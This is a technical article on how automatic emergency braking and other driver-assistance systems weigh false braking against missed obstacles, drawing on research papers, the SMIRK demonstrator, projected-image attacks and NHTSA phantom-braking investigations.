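# What driver-assistance systems should do when they suspect a false detection

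## How a driver-assistance system decides to brake, and the two ways it can be wrong

Driver-assistance systems support the human driver of a car or truck, who remains responsible for the driving. Many monitor the road ahead with radar, cameras or both, and some can apply the brakes on their own. The best known is automatic emergency braking (AEB), which brakes hard when a collision is imminent. It has been mandatory for newly registered cars in the European Union since July 2024, according to Betschinske and Peters (2025), in *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle*. A comparable requirement has yet to take effect in the United States, but the head of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) describes AEB as standard on almost all light vehicles, in a statement quoted in Land Line's *NHTSA*.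 These systems sometimes report obstacles that are not there. Often they also have evidence that the report is doubtful, but they must still either brake or not.

A car is travelling at 50 km/h when its radar begins to report a stationary object 14 metres ahead in the car's lane, while the camera image shows empty asphalt. At that speed the car covers 14 metres in one second.

The radar may be right, and the camera software may have failed to recognise a stalled car. But radar has known weaknesses with stationary objects. *Systematic Categorization of Influencing Factors on Radar-Based Perception* (2021) lists bridges and sign gantries, because radar measures height poorly and may not show whether a car can pass underneath. It also lists guard rails, and signals that bounce off several surfaces before returning and so seem to come from somewhere else. Tesla's favourite example, as Fortune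 (2016) reported it, was a soda can, whose hollow metal bottom reflects so strongly that it can register on radar as something large and dangerous.

### From sensor reading to brake command

A driver-assistance system goes through several steps between receiving a radar echo and braking, and a mistake in any of them can stop the car unnecessarily. Carmakers seldom publish these steps in detail. The Autoware Foundation's *Autonomous Emergency Braking (AEB)* describes much the same sequence in a module of open-source software for automated vehicles, though the module is not a production driver-assistance system.

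Sensor readings arrive as a cloud of points. The Autoware module discards the points that lie far from the car's expected path and groups the rest into clusters. By default, it then drops any cluster with fewer than ten points or with no point higher than 10 centimetres. It treats each remaining cluster as an object. These filters remove noise, but they can also remove real objects. According to its documentation, the module may not react to obstacles close to the ground.

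Tesla's radar took a snapshot every tenth of a second, and the company found it hard to tell much from a single one, according to Just Auto's *Tesla to make more use of radar for Autopilot*. Software therefore links detections from successive snapshots into a track, which shows where the object has been and how fast it is moving. The Autoware module uses the median of its recent speed estimates, so that one bad measurement does not determine the result.

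The module then predicts the car's own path over the next 1.5 seconds from its speed and rate of turn. If the predicted path bends too far, it crosses into the neighbouring lane and the module treats objects there as obstacles. The Autoware documentation names this as a possible cause of unwanted emergency stops. The system can also misjudge where an object is. *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking* (2026), an entry in a simulation contest for automated driving, reports a first configuration that braked at least a second before impact in 38 of 41 front collisions, but also braked in 29 of 46 runs with no hazard. Most of the false brakings were caused by real cars parked along the kerb. The camera software drew a flat box around each car, and from an oblique angle the lower corners of the box stuck out beyond the wheels and into the path.

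Where the object and the car's path overlap, the software computes the time to collision, which is the distance to the object divided by the closing speed. *UN Regulation No. 152* (United Nations, 2020), an international approval rule for emergency braking in cars and vans, uses this definition. Euro NCAP (2017), the European consumer crash-test programme, states the underlying assumption that both vehicles keep their present speed. This assumption can make a dangerous situation look safe. *Vision Zero* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2018) gives the example of a car travelling at 36 km/h, three centimetres behind another and 0.01 metres per second faster, which has a time to collision of three seconds.

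The last step compares the time to collision with a threshold. Betschinske and Peters built a simplified AEB for their experiments that counts a predicted collision only if it persists for more than 0.3 seconds. Their system brakes moderately when the time to collision is below 1.6 seconds and fully when it is below 0.6 seconds. They based both thresholds on a commercial system from 2009.

Some newer systems instead learn when to brake. *Scaling Learning-based AEB with Massive Unlabeled Data* (Wang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) describes one that the Chinese carmaker Li Auto has installed in hundreds of thousands of vehicles. A neural network takes in the last 60 frames of positions, speeds and accelerations for the car and everything it tracks, and produces a risk score between 0 and 1. The car still brakes when a set threshold is passed, but the threshold is a risk score rather than a number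 of seconds.

### Emergency braking, warnings and adaptive cruise control

Three functions can share the same sensors and respond to the same false detection quite differently.

AEB acts regardless of who is driving or whether they have asked for help. The original text of the United Nations rule requires a braking demand of at least 5 m/s², and many systems brake as hard as the tyres allow. SWOV, the Dutch institute for road safety research, notes that this is harder than drivers usually brake. When AEB brakes falsely, the sudden, hard braking surprises both the driver and anyone following closely.

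Forward collision warning only alerts the driver. Under the same United Nations rule, the alert for a vehicle ahead must come at least 0.8 seconds before emergency braking starts, if the system can anticipate the collision that early. A needless alert does little harm compared with needless braking. SWOV considers an unnecessary warning better than a missed one, as long as drivers still believe the system, whereas designers of a system that brakes are more likely to choose not to intervene when in doubt.

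Adaptive cruise control is a convenience feature that the driver switches on to keep a chosen speed and a distance to the vehicle ahead. It brakes as part of ordinary driving, usually much more gently than in an emergency, and it starts earlier because gentler braking needs more room. Its false braking is therefore milder. The car slows on an open motorway for no visible reason, and the driver can press the accelerator. People call both this and false emergency braking "phantom braking", so complaints are hard to interpret unless they record which function braked.

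### Four outcomes, and what "required" means

A braking decision has four possible outcomes, depending on whether the situation required braking and whether the system braked. The system can brake when the situation requires it (correct braking) or when it does not (false braking). A missed obstacle is a real obstacle that the system does not brake for, whether because the sensors never registered it or because the software dismissed it. Correct restraint, which makes up nearly all driving, is not braking when there is no need.

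*Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) gives the counts needed to calculate all four for simulated encounters between an automated vehicle and something crossing its path. Here, "required" means that a collision was coming and braking could have avoided it.

| | System braked | System did not brake |
|---|---|---|
| Braking required | Correct braking: 26,276 | Missed obstacle: 8,387 |
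| Braking not required | False braking: 799 | Correct restraint: 70,698 |

The system missed almost a quarter of the avoidable collisions and braked falsely in about one harmless trial in ninety. Checks across consecutive scans keep false braking down. The designers chose this balance because the system is only a last-resort brake for sudden intrusions into the vehicle's path, and they expect the main driving system to deal first with any crossing that stays visible for several scans. Even so, one in ninety would be far too many on real roads, where harmless encounters outnumber collisions by much more than in any simulation of this kind.

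A prototype close to the 50 km/h case errs in the other direction. In *Radar Guided Camera Verification for Automatic Emergency Braking* (2026), the radar locates a possible obstacle and the camera software only checks whether something is at that spot. The prototype braked in all 33 staged threats and in all 3 sessions without a threat. Three sessions are too few to estimate a false-trigger rate, but according to the paper, a stricter threshold would probably reduce false triggers and also prevent some correct ones.

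Production systems tend to err towards not braking. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, who work for the supplier Mobileye, say that manufacturers tune AEB for an extremely low rate of false positives, which results in a much higher rate of missed vehicles. They were promoting their own alternative, so they had reason to portray AEB as braking too rarely, but SWOV, which has no product to sell, describes the same tendency. When AAA (2024), the American motoring organisation, ran cars towards a target at up to 35 mph (56 km/h), the 2024 models avoided every collision, while models from 2017 and 2018 avoided 51%. The newer models missed far fewer obstacles, but the test could not measure false braking because there was always a target to hit.

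Changing the braking threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, while better perception or better training can reduce both. Wang and colleagues tested several versions of their system in simulation and gave each two scores out of 100, one for avoiding or softening 2,000 accidents and one for not intervening in 6,000 harmless but misleading scenes. The rule-based system scored 47.5 on accidents and 96.2 on harmless scenes. One standard way of training on unlabelled data raised the accident score to 62.4 but lowered the harmless-scene score to 81.7. Their own method scored 67.8 and 97.7. They also report more than 100 correct activations for each false one over the first 10 million kilometres on the road, during which the system logged its decisions but did not brake. This is the company's own figure, and the ratio does not count obstacles for which the system never triggered.

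False detection also differs from false braking. A false detection causes no false braking if the system dismisses it in time. A real object can also cause false braking, for example when the software predicts that a pedestrian will keep walking but the pedestrian stops at the kerb.

Whether braking for that pedestrian was false also depends on what "required" means. Betschinske and Peters find three uses of the word. Some researchers say braking was required if it matched what the user expected. Others say it was required if the situation was critical enough on some objective measure of risk, although no such measure is generally accepted. Still others say it was required only if a collision would have followed without it. If the car brakes for the pedestrian at the kerb, the braking is false by the third definition but correct on many measures of risk. By the first definition, the answer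 depends on what the driver expected.

Professional reviewers have the same problem. Li Auto's annotators had different tolerances for risk and disagreed about moments close to the trigger point. Wang and colleagues removed some 70,000 of about a million labelled samples from the reference set used in training because a first model could not reproduce their labels.

When the system detects an object that does not exist, the three meanings mostly agree, because there was no impending collision, no danger, and nothing for the driver to expect. They can still differ if the scene is dangerous for some other reason. Betschinske and Peters, whose paper proposes an outcome-based rule for sorting recorded brakings, warn that a human reviewer may then approve a braking that the system performed for a nonexistent object.

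### The time budget

A system can check a doubtful detection only for as long as braking would still help. A car at speed v that brakes with constant deceleration a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. If the obstacle is stationary, the closing speed is v itself, and dividing the distance by v gives the time to collision at which full braking must begin:

t = v / (2a)

The last braking point is the latest point at which a car can start braking and still avoid a collision. Hard braking on a dry road reaches about 0.9 g, or 8.8 m/s². At that rate, a car travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) must start braking about 0.8 seconds, or 11 metres, before it would hit a stationary obstacle. At 100 km/h, it must start about 1.6 seconds, or 44 metres, before impact. Doubling the speed doubles the time and quadruples the distance. Weaker braking has to start earlier. At the United Nations minimum of 5 m/s²,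 the time for 50 km/h rises to 1.4 seconds.

The formula assumes that brakes reach full deceleration instantly. In *Study of the Application of Steering Support Systems*, Esquer, Aparicio and colleagues used a more realistic profile for a compact car, with a delay of 0.065 seconds followed by a steady rise to 10 m/s² over another 0.4 seconds. At 50 km/h, their last braking point is 13.2 metres, or 0.95 seconds, from the obstacle, compared with 0.69 seconds under the formula for the same deceleration. The delay and gradual rise therefore add about a quarter of a second. For the car with one second left, the formula at 0.9 g allows 0.2 seconds for further checks, but realistic brakes leave practically no time for them.

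Braking still reduces the impact speed after it is too late to avoid a collision. Full braking that starts when the object is half a second away cuts the impact speed from 50 km/h to about 30, again assuming the brakes act instantly. The one-second case is harsh, because the system's time to decide starts when it first detects the object. If the radar had detected the object at 60 metres, the system would have had more than three seconds to gather evidence before it had to decide whether to brake.

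Higher speeds also narrow the window for braking, because the car must start braking earlier to avoid a collision. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reported in 2018 that carmakers' systems never began to brake at a time to collision above 2 seconds, to keep false braking rare. The American standard for AEB, which has not yet taken effect, requires full avoidance of a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph (100 km/h), according to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*. At that closing speed, a car with realistic brakes must start braking by a time to collision of about 1.8 seconds. A system that kept to the old 2-second limit would have about 0.2 seconds in which braking was both permitted and sufficient.

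Drivers can also avoid a collision by steering. Esquer and colleagues calculate that at 60 km/h a car must start braking 18.2 metres before a stationary car but can still swerve around it from 16.8 metres. A driver who plans to change lanes late may therefore consider well-timed emergency braking needless, even though the obstacle is real and the calculation is correct.

When two sensors disagree and the last braking point is close, the system has five broad options. It can brake fully, which causes a violent and needless stop if the detection is false. It can brake gently, which lowers the speed, moves the last braking point closer to the obstacle and allows time for more sensor frames. It can keep its speed and wait for the next frames, which may show whether the object is real, but at 50 km/h the car travels 1.4 metres every tenth of a second. The developmental automated driving system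 in the Uber test vehicle that killed a pedestrian in 2018 withheld braking by design and relied on a human operator. The driver-assistance system can also ask the driver, whose reaction time then uses up part of the time left to brake. Finally, it can ignore the detection, which leaves the driver to avoid the object alone if it is real.

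## How a system comes to suspect its own detection

These five options all require the system to have some reason to doubt a detection. That reason comes from plausibility checks, which the system runs on its own detections. The system cannot directly establish whether an object exists, so it can only measure something about the detection, such as how long it has lasted or whether a second sensor also detects the object, and compare the result with what real obstacles usually produce.

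Some real obstacles resemble false detections. A child who runs out from behind a parked van has been in view for no longer than a stray radar echo. No known measurement completely separates real obstacles from false detections, so any limit designers set will make the system reject some real obstacles. The simulated emergency brake in *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking* ignored objects outside a corridor with a lateral limit of 1.3 metres, and some of the obstacles that the car hit stayed outside this corridor until shortly before impact. When the developers replayed the runs with a limit of 2 metres and no trimming at the edges, the software detected most of these obstacles earlier, but it also braked falsely.

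The more checks a detection must pass, the more real obstacles the system rejects. If five checks each pass 98% of real obstacles and err independently, only about 90% of real obstacles pass all five.

### Disagreement between sensors

In the 50 km/h example, the radar reported an object and the camera showed empty road. Software finds such a disagreement by converting the object positions from both sensors to common coordinates and looking for pairs that match in position and speed. It treats a radar object as confirmed if a camera object matches it, and as doubtful otherwise. The designers have to decide what the system should do about a doubtful object.

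Designers can require two sensors to agree before the car brakes, or they can let either one trigger braking. Suppose that each sensor misses 2% of real obstacles and produces a false detection in one of every 1,000 harmless encounters, and that the errors are independent. Requiring agreement cuts false detections to one in a million encounters but raises missed obstacles to almost 4%. Letting either sensor trigger braking cuts missed obstacles to 0.04% but raises false detections to about two in 1,000. These numbers are illustrative, and combining real sensors helps less because a single cause, such as dirt or heavy spray, can impair both.

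A sensor can also fail to confirm a real object for ordinary reasons. Camera software trained on pictures of cars, cyclists and pedestrians may have no category for a mattress. A knock to the bumper can turn the radar by a degree or two, which shifts the measured position of an object 60 metres away sideways by one or two metres, so the system no longer matches it to the camera's detection.

Bad weather makes a missing confirmation even less informative. In *Did You Miss the Sign?*, Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub (2019) ran a traffic-sign detector on Belgian road images and kept only detections with a score of at least 0.5. The detector missed 25% of the signs in the ordinary images, 50% with simulated rain and 60% with simulated fog. The detector is old and signs are not obstacles, but a system that always required camera confirmation at the same score would miss real objects in much the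 same way, most often when drivers also see poorly.

Rahman and colleagues propose the opposite check, which looks for objects that the detector wrongly discarded. They noticed that a missed sign usually still causes strong activity in the detector's neural network at the sign's location. A second network examines these active areas and raises an alarm if one resembles a missed sign. When they set it to find 80% of the missed signs, about 90% of its alarms were correct on ordinary images and 76.5% in simulated fog. In the radar example, such a check could help distinguish a camera image of an empty road from one in which the software had nearly recognised a car.

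### Persistence over several frames

Noise tends to come and go, while a real obstacle stays where it is or moves smoothly. A persistence check therefore accepts an object once its track, which links detections from successive frames, covers a minimum number of frames or length of time. For example, the simplified emergency brake that Betschinske and Peters built requires a collision prediction to persist for more than 0.3 seconds.

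Checking that a detection persists across several frames always delays braking. At ten frames per second, requiring three frames adds at least 0.2 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 2.8 metres. The check therefore works worst for obstacles that come into view late.

A system can also discard the tracking history of a real obstacle. In one simulated run in *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking*, the estimated distance to an obstacle jumped suddenly. The software treated the jump as a break in the track and started a new track, and the car began to brake only about half a second before impact.

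Some filters suppress flickering by requiring a stronger signal before they change state, rather than by counting frames. *LSRE* (Cheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses this method, called hysteresis, in a risk monitor for automated vehicles. The monitor scores the scene ten times a second, giving safer situations higher scores. An alarm starts only when the score falls to a lower threshold and ends only when it rises to an upper one. The gap between the thresholds keeps small fluctuations from switching the alarm on and off repeatedly, but a sharp drop in the score can still raise the alarm within one frame.

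The researchers tested the filter on 30 minutes of normal driving in CARLA, a driving simulator. It reduced the monitor's false alarms from 8.29% of frames to 0.98%. The monitor looks for breaches of social rules of the road, not for obstacles. Such breaches include failing to make way for an emergency vehicle, misreading a temporary lane layout at a construction site and not stopping for a school bus. None of these situations occurred in the 30 minutes, so every alarm was false.

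The remaining 0.98% comes to roughly 18 seconds of false alarm in half an hour. That may be tolerable for a signal used to plan a vehicle's route and speed, but it would be far too much for an emergency brake. The filter must also suppress some true alarms, because a real risk whose score settles between the two thresholds never triggers an alarm. Cheng and colleagues do not compare missed risks with and without the filter, so their result shows only the filter's benefit.

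### Unstable classification

Camera software usually gives each object a class, such as car, cyclist or pedestrian, and a confidence score. A stability check measures how often the class changes or how far the score swings as the software tracks one object across frames. If the changes are large, the system treats the detection as less reliable. For example, the software may classify a shadow as a car in one frame and find no clear match in the next, whereas it normally keeps classifying a car in plain view as a car.

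But the label depends on the training examples as well as on the object. Someone pushing a bicycle or riding in a wheelchair, or a trailer lying on its side, may not fit any one class the software has learned. The developmental automated driving system in the Uber test vehicle changed its classification of the pedestrian several times before the impact. In such cases, the changing label strongly suggests that the software can't identify the object, but it is poor evidence that nothing is there. If a system dismisses objects because their labels change, the people it dismisses will tend to be those who look least like the training examples.

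A related check compares an object's movement with what is normal for its class, but this can lead a system to ignore a real person. ISO 21448, an international standard on hazards from systems that work as designed but perceive too little, gives the example of a person on a skateboard whom detection software ignores because the person moves faster than the walking pedestrians in the training data. *PCICF* (Gu, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues, 2025) repeats this example.

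### Known locations of harmless objects

A bridge or sign gantry that causes a false detection in one car's radar will probably cause one in the next car's too. A system can therefore keep a list of places where harmless objects cause false detections. It takes the car's position and direction from satellite navigation and works out where the detected object is. If the object is close enough to a place on the list, the system gives the detection less weight or ignores it. Tesla announced a list of this kind in 2016. Its cars were to record stationary radar objects, and if several cars drove safely past one, the company would add its location to the list.

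The list describes what usually stands at a place, but traffic can change what is there in seconds. If a car breaks down under a listed bridge, its echo comes from almost the same position as the bridge's. Position errors make this worse because the system has to allow for them when matching. A tolerance of 10 metres in each direction covers 20 metres of road, enough for four stationary cars. The system can narrow the match by also comparing the echo's strength and extent with earlier recordings, but then a harmless echo that varies with the weather or the angle of approach may no longer match. The system also can't use the list to recognise a gantry that went up last week.

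### Out-of-distribution detection

A neural network produces an answer for any image, including one that resembles nothing in its training data, and its confidence score may be high even when the answer is wrong. Out-of-distribution detection calculates how far the camera image, or the part of it that contains the object, differs from the training data, and flags it if the difference exceeds a limit.

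Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, distinguish this kind of monitoring from checks on the network's output and from checks on the activity in its inner layers. Their own monitor judges the conditions in which the camera took the picture. It describes each image by properties such as weather, type of road, time of day and contrast, and sorts similar images into groups. For each group, it then calculates how often the detector was wrong:

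error rate = images with a detection error / all images in the group

One group of driving conditions might centre on clear weather, a city street, daylight and a contrast of 0.67, with few detector errors. When the car encounters conditions that match a group with many errors, the monitor marks the detector's output as unreliable. On the dataset that Salvi and colleagues used, their monitor improved safety more than competing monitors did while still letting the vehicle perform its task.

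Error rates are harder to estimate for rare conditions because there are fewer images of them. If the detector was wrong in 5 of 100 foggy images, the usual 95% margin of error is about 4 percentage points, so the true rate could be as high as 9%. Salvi and colleagues add such a margin to their estimates. The monitor also applies one reliability rating to everything in view, so if it flags the detector as unreliable at night in the rain, it flags the correct detections along with the wrong ones.

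An automated vehicle can respond to that kind of distrust by slowing down or stopping. In emergency braking, however, distrust can lead the system to reject the detection, and the car then keeps its speed.

### SMIRK: a complete chain of checks

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system that Swedish research institutes and companies developed as a demonstration. They published the code, test data and safety analysis, so every step is open to inspection. SMIRK has run only in a very simple simulation: a country road in clear daylight, a car travelling at up to 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

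The radar tracks an object, and the software calculates the time to collision. If that time is below 4 seconds, SMIRK passes the latest camera image to a neural network that looks for pedestrians. The network must find one with a confidence score of at least 0.448. The developers chose this value using 27,843 images, aiming for no more than one false positive per 1,000 images.

The detection then goes through what the developers call the safety cage. An out-of-distribution detector examines the image of the supposed pedestrian, and a set of simple rules catches anything physically impossible, such as a pedestrian flying through the air. If the detection passes, SMIRK brakes with full force.

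The out-of-distribution detector is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image and then tries to restore it. SMIRK's version compresses the input by almost 97%. Because it was trained only on the training images, it should restore a familiar-looking pedestrian well and an unfamiliar object badly. SMIRK rejects the object if the mean squared difference between the original and restored pixels exceeds 0.004. At first the developers fed the whole camera image into the autoencoder, but the background obscured the differences between objects. They then cropped the image to the detected object and stretched it to the proportions of an average pedestrian, which worked better.

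The limit of 0.004 was chosen on a validation set that contained pedestrians and some cylinders as foreign objects. At roughly this value, the number of rejected images equals the number of foreign ones, so the check rejects one pedestrian for every cylinder it lets through. The method gives both errors the same weight, although accepting a cylinder stands for needless braking and rejecting a pedestrian stands for hitting a person.

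SMIRK applies the check only to objects at least 10 metres away, because the autoencoder could not reliably tell cylinders from pedestrians at closer range. Once SMIRK has rejected an object, it keeps rejecting it, whatever later frames contain.

Engineers who had not developed the network tested it on separate images, with figures that did not appear in the training data: a woman in business clothes, a child, a male construction worker, cubes and pyramids. They compared the network alone with the network followed by the autoencoder.

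| Result on the verification images | Network alone | With autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| False positives within 80 m | 330 | 23 |
| Missed pedestrians within 80 m | 210 | 2,972 |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | 165 | 2,927 |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The autoencoder reduced SMIRK's rate of false positives per image from 0.21%, which was above the system's own limit of 0.1%, to 0.015%. It rejected every cube and pyramid that the network had misclassified as a pedestrian. The remaining false positives were real pedestrians with badly fitting bounding boxes, and braking for them would have been right.

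With the autoencoder, SMIRK produced 307 fewer false positives but missed 2,762 more images of pedestrians, or nine for each false positive removed. That ratio reflects the test set, in which about 152,000 images within 80 metres showed a pedestrian and fewer than 6,000 did not. In real traffic, images without a pedestrian are the majority, so the rates are more informative. The autoencoder cut false positives from a few per cent of the images without a pedestrian to none, and raised misses from 0.14% to about 2% of the images with one.

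All of the additional misses occurred within 50 metres, where there is the least time to correct them. The miss rate at that range rose from 0.18% to 3.2%, still below the project's limit of 7%. With the autoencoder, 2.3% of five-frame sequences contained two or more misses. This meets the 3% limit applied in the project's test report but exceeds the 1% limit set in its requirements.

Of the 2,762 additional misses, 2,546 were of the construction worker, 203 of the child and 13 of the woman. The men in the training data wore casual or business clothes, so clothing is a likely reason for the worker's high count, although the child was also new to the system and had far fewer additional misses. The check worked as its designers intended by rejecting what looked unlike the training data, which included a person at work on the road.

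These tests counted single images. Because SMIRK never rechecks an object it has rejected, a wrong rejection in one frame beyond 10 metres could cancel braking for the rest of the approach. The share of approaches with no braking could therefore exceed 3.2%.

The tests of the complete system found no such case. In all 25 scenarios with a pedestrian, SMIRK began to brake in the first frame in which the time to collision was below 4 seconds, and it avoided 23 collisions. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres ahead of the car. SMIRK never braked in the 13 scenarios with cubes, cones and other shapes, and the developers report the same success when they repeated the scenarios with small random changes. But only four of the 25 pedestrian scenarios involved the construction worker, too few to expose an error that affects a few per cent of images.

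The checks took a median of 22 milliseconds and a maximum of 52, during which a car at 50 km/h travels less than a metre. SMIRK also has time for them because it starts 4 seconds ahead. At 50 km/h, that is 56 metres, over four times the distance at which a car with realistic brakes must begin to stop. In one run, a car travelling at 46 km/h never came closer than 36 metres to the pedestrian. Many drivers would consider full braking at such a distance a false alarm, even with a real pedestrian on the road.

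#### Why SMIRK's developers accepted more misses

The developers built the safety cage after a hazard analysis in which all the partner organisations took part. The analysis rated each error by severity and controllability, which is how well the people involved can avert harm once the malfunction has occurred. A missed pedestrian was rated very high in severity but also high in controllability, because the driver can still brake. False braking, which the project calls ghost braking, was rated high in severity, because it can be fatal, and very low in controllability, because the driver would have no chance to counteract it.

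These ratings favour a strict check because they rely on an attentive driver to avoid the pedestrians whom the system wrongly dismisses. But emergency braking matters most when the driver has not reacted, since an attentive driver will usually brake well before the system needs to. By the time a distracted driver notices the pedestrian, braking may no longer prevent the collision, and a rating of high controllability looks too generous in that case. The rating for false braking is also broad, covering both a hard stop in front of a lorry and the same stop on an empty country road, which is the only kind of road SMIRK drives on.

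#### How far the results carry over

SMIRK's false positives differ from the radar's phantom object in the 50 km/h example. The project counts any braking for something other than a pedestrian as false, even if a real traffic cone or animal is in the way, and leaves those to other functions in the car. Its tests therefore measure how well the system distinguishes people from other solid objects, not how well it recognises radar noise.

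The simulator also makes foreign objects far too uniform. Its scenes contain only what developers put there, while real roads also have shadows, reflections, blowing plastic bags and posters of people. Borg and colleagues had to add cylinders to the training images before the network could tell basic shapes from people. The radar test was simpler still, because all the simulated pedestrians shared one radar signature and all the shapes shared another.

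Gu and colleagues later extended the dataset by creating 104 crossing patterns with up to three people coming from each side, because they considered single pedestrians too unrepresentative of city junctions. Their software condenses a filmed crossing into a barcode-like pattern and looks for the closest match among the 104. They suggest that the software might also serve as an out-of-distribution detector on board robotaxis, since a crossing that matches none of the patterns would be unfamiliar. However, their experiments classify crossings in recorded video and do not establish whether a better safety cage would reject fewer construction workers.

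### Deliberate fakes

Someone can also create a false detection on purpose. Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) showed in *Phantom of the ADAS* that two commercial driver-assistance systems, the Tesla Model X's and the Mobileye 630, mistook flat images for real objects. The Tesla braked for a picture of a pedestrian projected onto the road. It also stopped in the middle of a road because a stop sign appeared for 125 milliseconds in a digital billboard advertisement. The Mobileye device issued false notifications under similar conditions.

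Two of the ordinary checks should have helped. A rule that a detection must persist for 0.3 seconds would have rejected an image that lasted 125 milliseconds, though not one that stayed on the screen longer. A projected pedestrian has no body to reflect radar, so comparing the sensors should also have raised doubts. Nassi and colleagues suspect that Tesla followed a "better safe than sorry" policy and accepted the camera's detection even though no other sensor confirmed it. Their guess fits a system in which either sensor can trigger braking.

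Their proposed remedy needs only the camera. Four small neural networks each assess a different property of the detected object: the light it reflects, whether it fits its surroundings, its surface texture, and its depth. A further step combines the four results into a verdict of real or fake. In their tests, the detector had a true-positive rate of 0.994 and a false-positive rate of zero, so it misjudged six in every 1,000 objects in one group, either the real objects or the fakes, and none in the other. If the misjudged objects were fakes, a braking system that relied on the verdict would still make a few needless stops, but if they were real, it would ignore them.

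Fakes have also continued to develop. *PHANTOM* (2025) reports that visual illusions that look right only from a certain angle still deceive several camera detectors, and that current defences have limited practical use.

A system that dismisses suspicious objects gives an attacker a second option, since they can try to make a real obstacle look suspicious. They only have to make the obstacle fail one check that the system treats as decisive, rather than hide it from the sensors. Under a rule like SMIRK's, which never reconsiders a rejected object, the obstacle would have to fail only once. The car may then run over a real person, which is worse than stopping needlessly for a fake object.

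The same error can happen without an attacker. A pedestrian in front of an illuminated billboard, or lit from an unusual angle, may have the properties the software uses to recognise a projection. Tests of a detector of fakes therefore need to include real people in such settings as well as projected ones. SMIRK's safety analysis does not cover errors caused deliberately, because it follows ISO 21448, which covers foreseeable misuse but excludes attacks.

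## What false braking and missed obstacles cost on the road

SMIRK's developers had to weigh false braking against missed obstacles by judgement, because their system had never been on a road. Production cars and trucks provide evidence on both errors, but the evidence on missed obstacles is much better. Researchers can study missed obstacles using police reports on millions of crashes, while most of what regulators know about false braking comes from drivers' complaints.

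### American investigations of false braking

NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation collects complaints from vehicle owners and opens a preliminary evaluation when the complaints form a pattern. If the concern remains, the office begins an engineering analysis, in which investigators examine the vehicles as well as the complaints and crash data, as TFLcar's *NHTSA Intensifies Investigation Into Honda Insight, Passport Over Automatic Braking System Problem* explains.

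The largest investigation covered 695,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars from model years 2021 and 2022. It concerned adaptive cruise control and two packages that also steer, Autopilot and Full Self-Driving. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), which closed the case on 29 June 2026, treats the alleged defect as separate from AEB and notes that it did not occur when those three functions were off.

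In a typical complaint, a car at highway speed slowed by 10 to 20 mph (16 to 32 km/h) within one to three seconds, although the driver saw no vehicle ahead in the lane. Many drivers mentioned sunshine and shadows on the road. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking, and the cars neither stopped completely nor left their lane. NHTSA identified no collisions among about 25,900 reports and closed the case because the demonstrated hazard was low. It added that closing the case did not rule out a safety-related defect.

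Some of Tesla's complaint and field data were consistent with the effects of the company's switch in mid-2021 from combined radar and cameras to cameras alone. Removing the radar would have ended its false detections of bridges and soda cans, but it would also have left no other sensor to check whether a shadow detected by a camera was a real obstacle.

In May 2023 NHTSA began to examine reports that AEB in Freightliner and Western Star trucks, both made by Daimler Trucks North America, had braked hard with nothing ahead. In October 2025 the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis covering an estimated 250,000 trucks from model years 2017 to 2022. NHTSA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025) cites 347 reports, of which 24 involve a crash, 13 an alleged injury and one a death. Land Line described the investigation as still active in November 2026.

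The Honda case, which also concerns AEB, began in March 2024 and covered 250,712 Insight and Passport cars after owners alleged sudden braking without an obstacle, according to NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2024). In January 2025 the agency upgraded the case and added the 2023 Passport, for a total of 295,125 cars. Honda suggested that some customers may not have adequately understood the system and its limits. According to NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025), many owners told the agency that dealers could not reproduce the braking or had called it normal. No recall or closing report appears to have followed.

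| | Tesla | Daimler trucks | Honda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function | Adaptive cruise control, Autopilot, Full Self-Driving | AEB | AEB |
| Vehicles | 695,000 | 250,000 | 295,125 |
| Reports | About 25,900 | 347 | 475 |
| Reports per 1,000 vehicles | 37 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Reports of a crash | 0 | 24 | 3 |
| Crashes as a share of reports | 0% | 6.9% | 0.6% |
| Status | Closed June 2026 | Engineering analysis | Engineering analysis |

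The table doesn't show that Teslas braked falsely 27 times as often as the trucks, because nobody knows how many false brakings occurred or how far the vehicles drove, and people don't report every event. Publicity also affects how many people complain. Complaints to NHTSA about the Teslas rose from 99 at the end of 2021 to 314 by mid-February 2022, a period that coincided with a Tesla recall and several press reports.

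The number of reports can also differ greatly from the number of vehicles. The Tesla file separately lists a count of 3,547 unique vehicles, with no further explanation. If all 25,900 reports came from these vehicles, each accounted for about seven on average, and only 0.5% of the fleet was affected.

The later fall in Tesla complaints is just as hard to interpret. NHTSA counted 45 incidents in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. Tesla had released software updates in February and March 2022 to reduce unexpected braking, and they may have worked, but some owners may also have stopped using cruise control or stopped filing complaints.

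The crash reports are allegations, and NHTSA says only that they "may relate" to the defect. Its counts are also sometimes inconsistent. The Honda document lists three injury incidents in its table but two in its text, and the Daimler document lists one fatal incident but zero deaths. When the Honda case opened, Motor1 noted that it was unknown how fast the cars were going, where the incidents happened, or whether cruise control was on.

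### What may explain the difference

Braking force probably explains much of it. The middle of the range in the Tesla complaints is a loss of 15 mph in two seconds. That is a deceleration of about 3.4 m/s², well under half the 8.8 m/s² of full braking on a dry road.

The effect on a following car depends on how much speed the car in front loses. Suppose that the driver behind starts at the same speed and copies the braking exactly, but only after a reaction time. The gap between the cars then shrinks by at most

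gap lost = speed lost × reaction time

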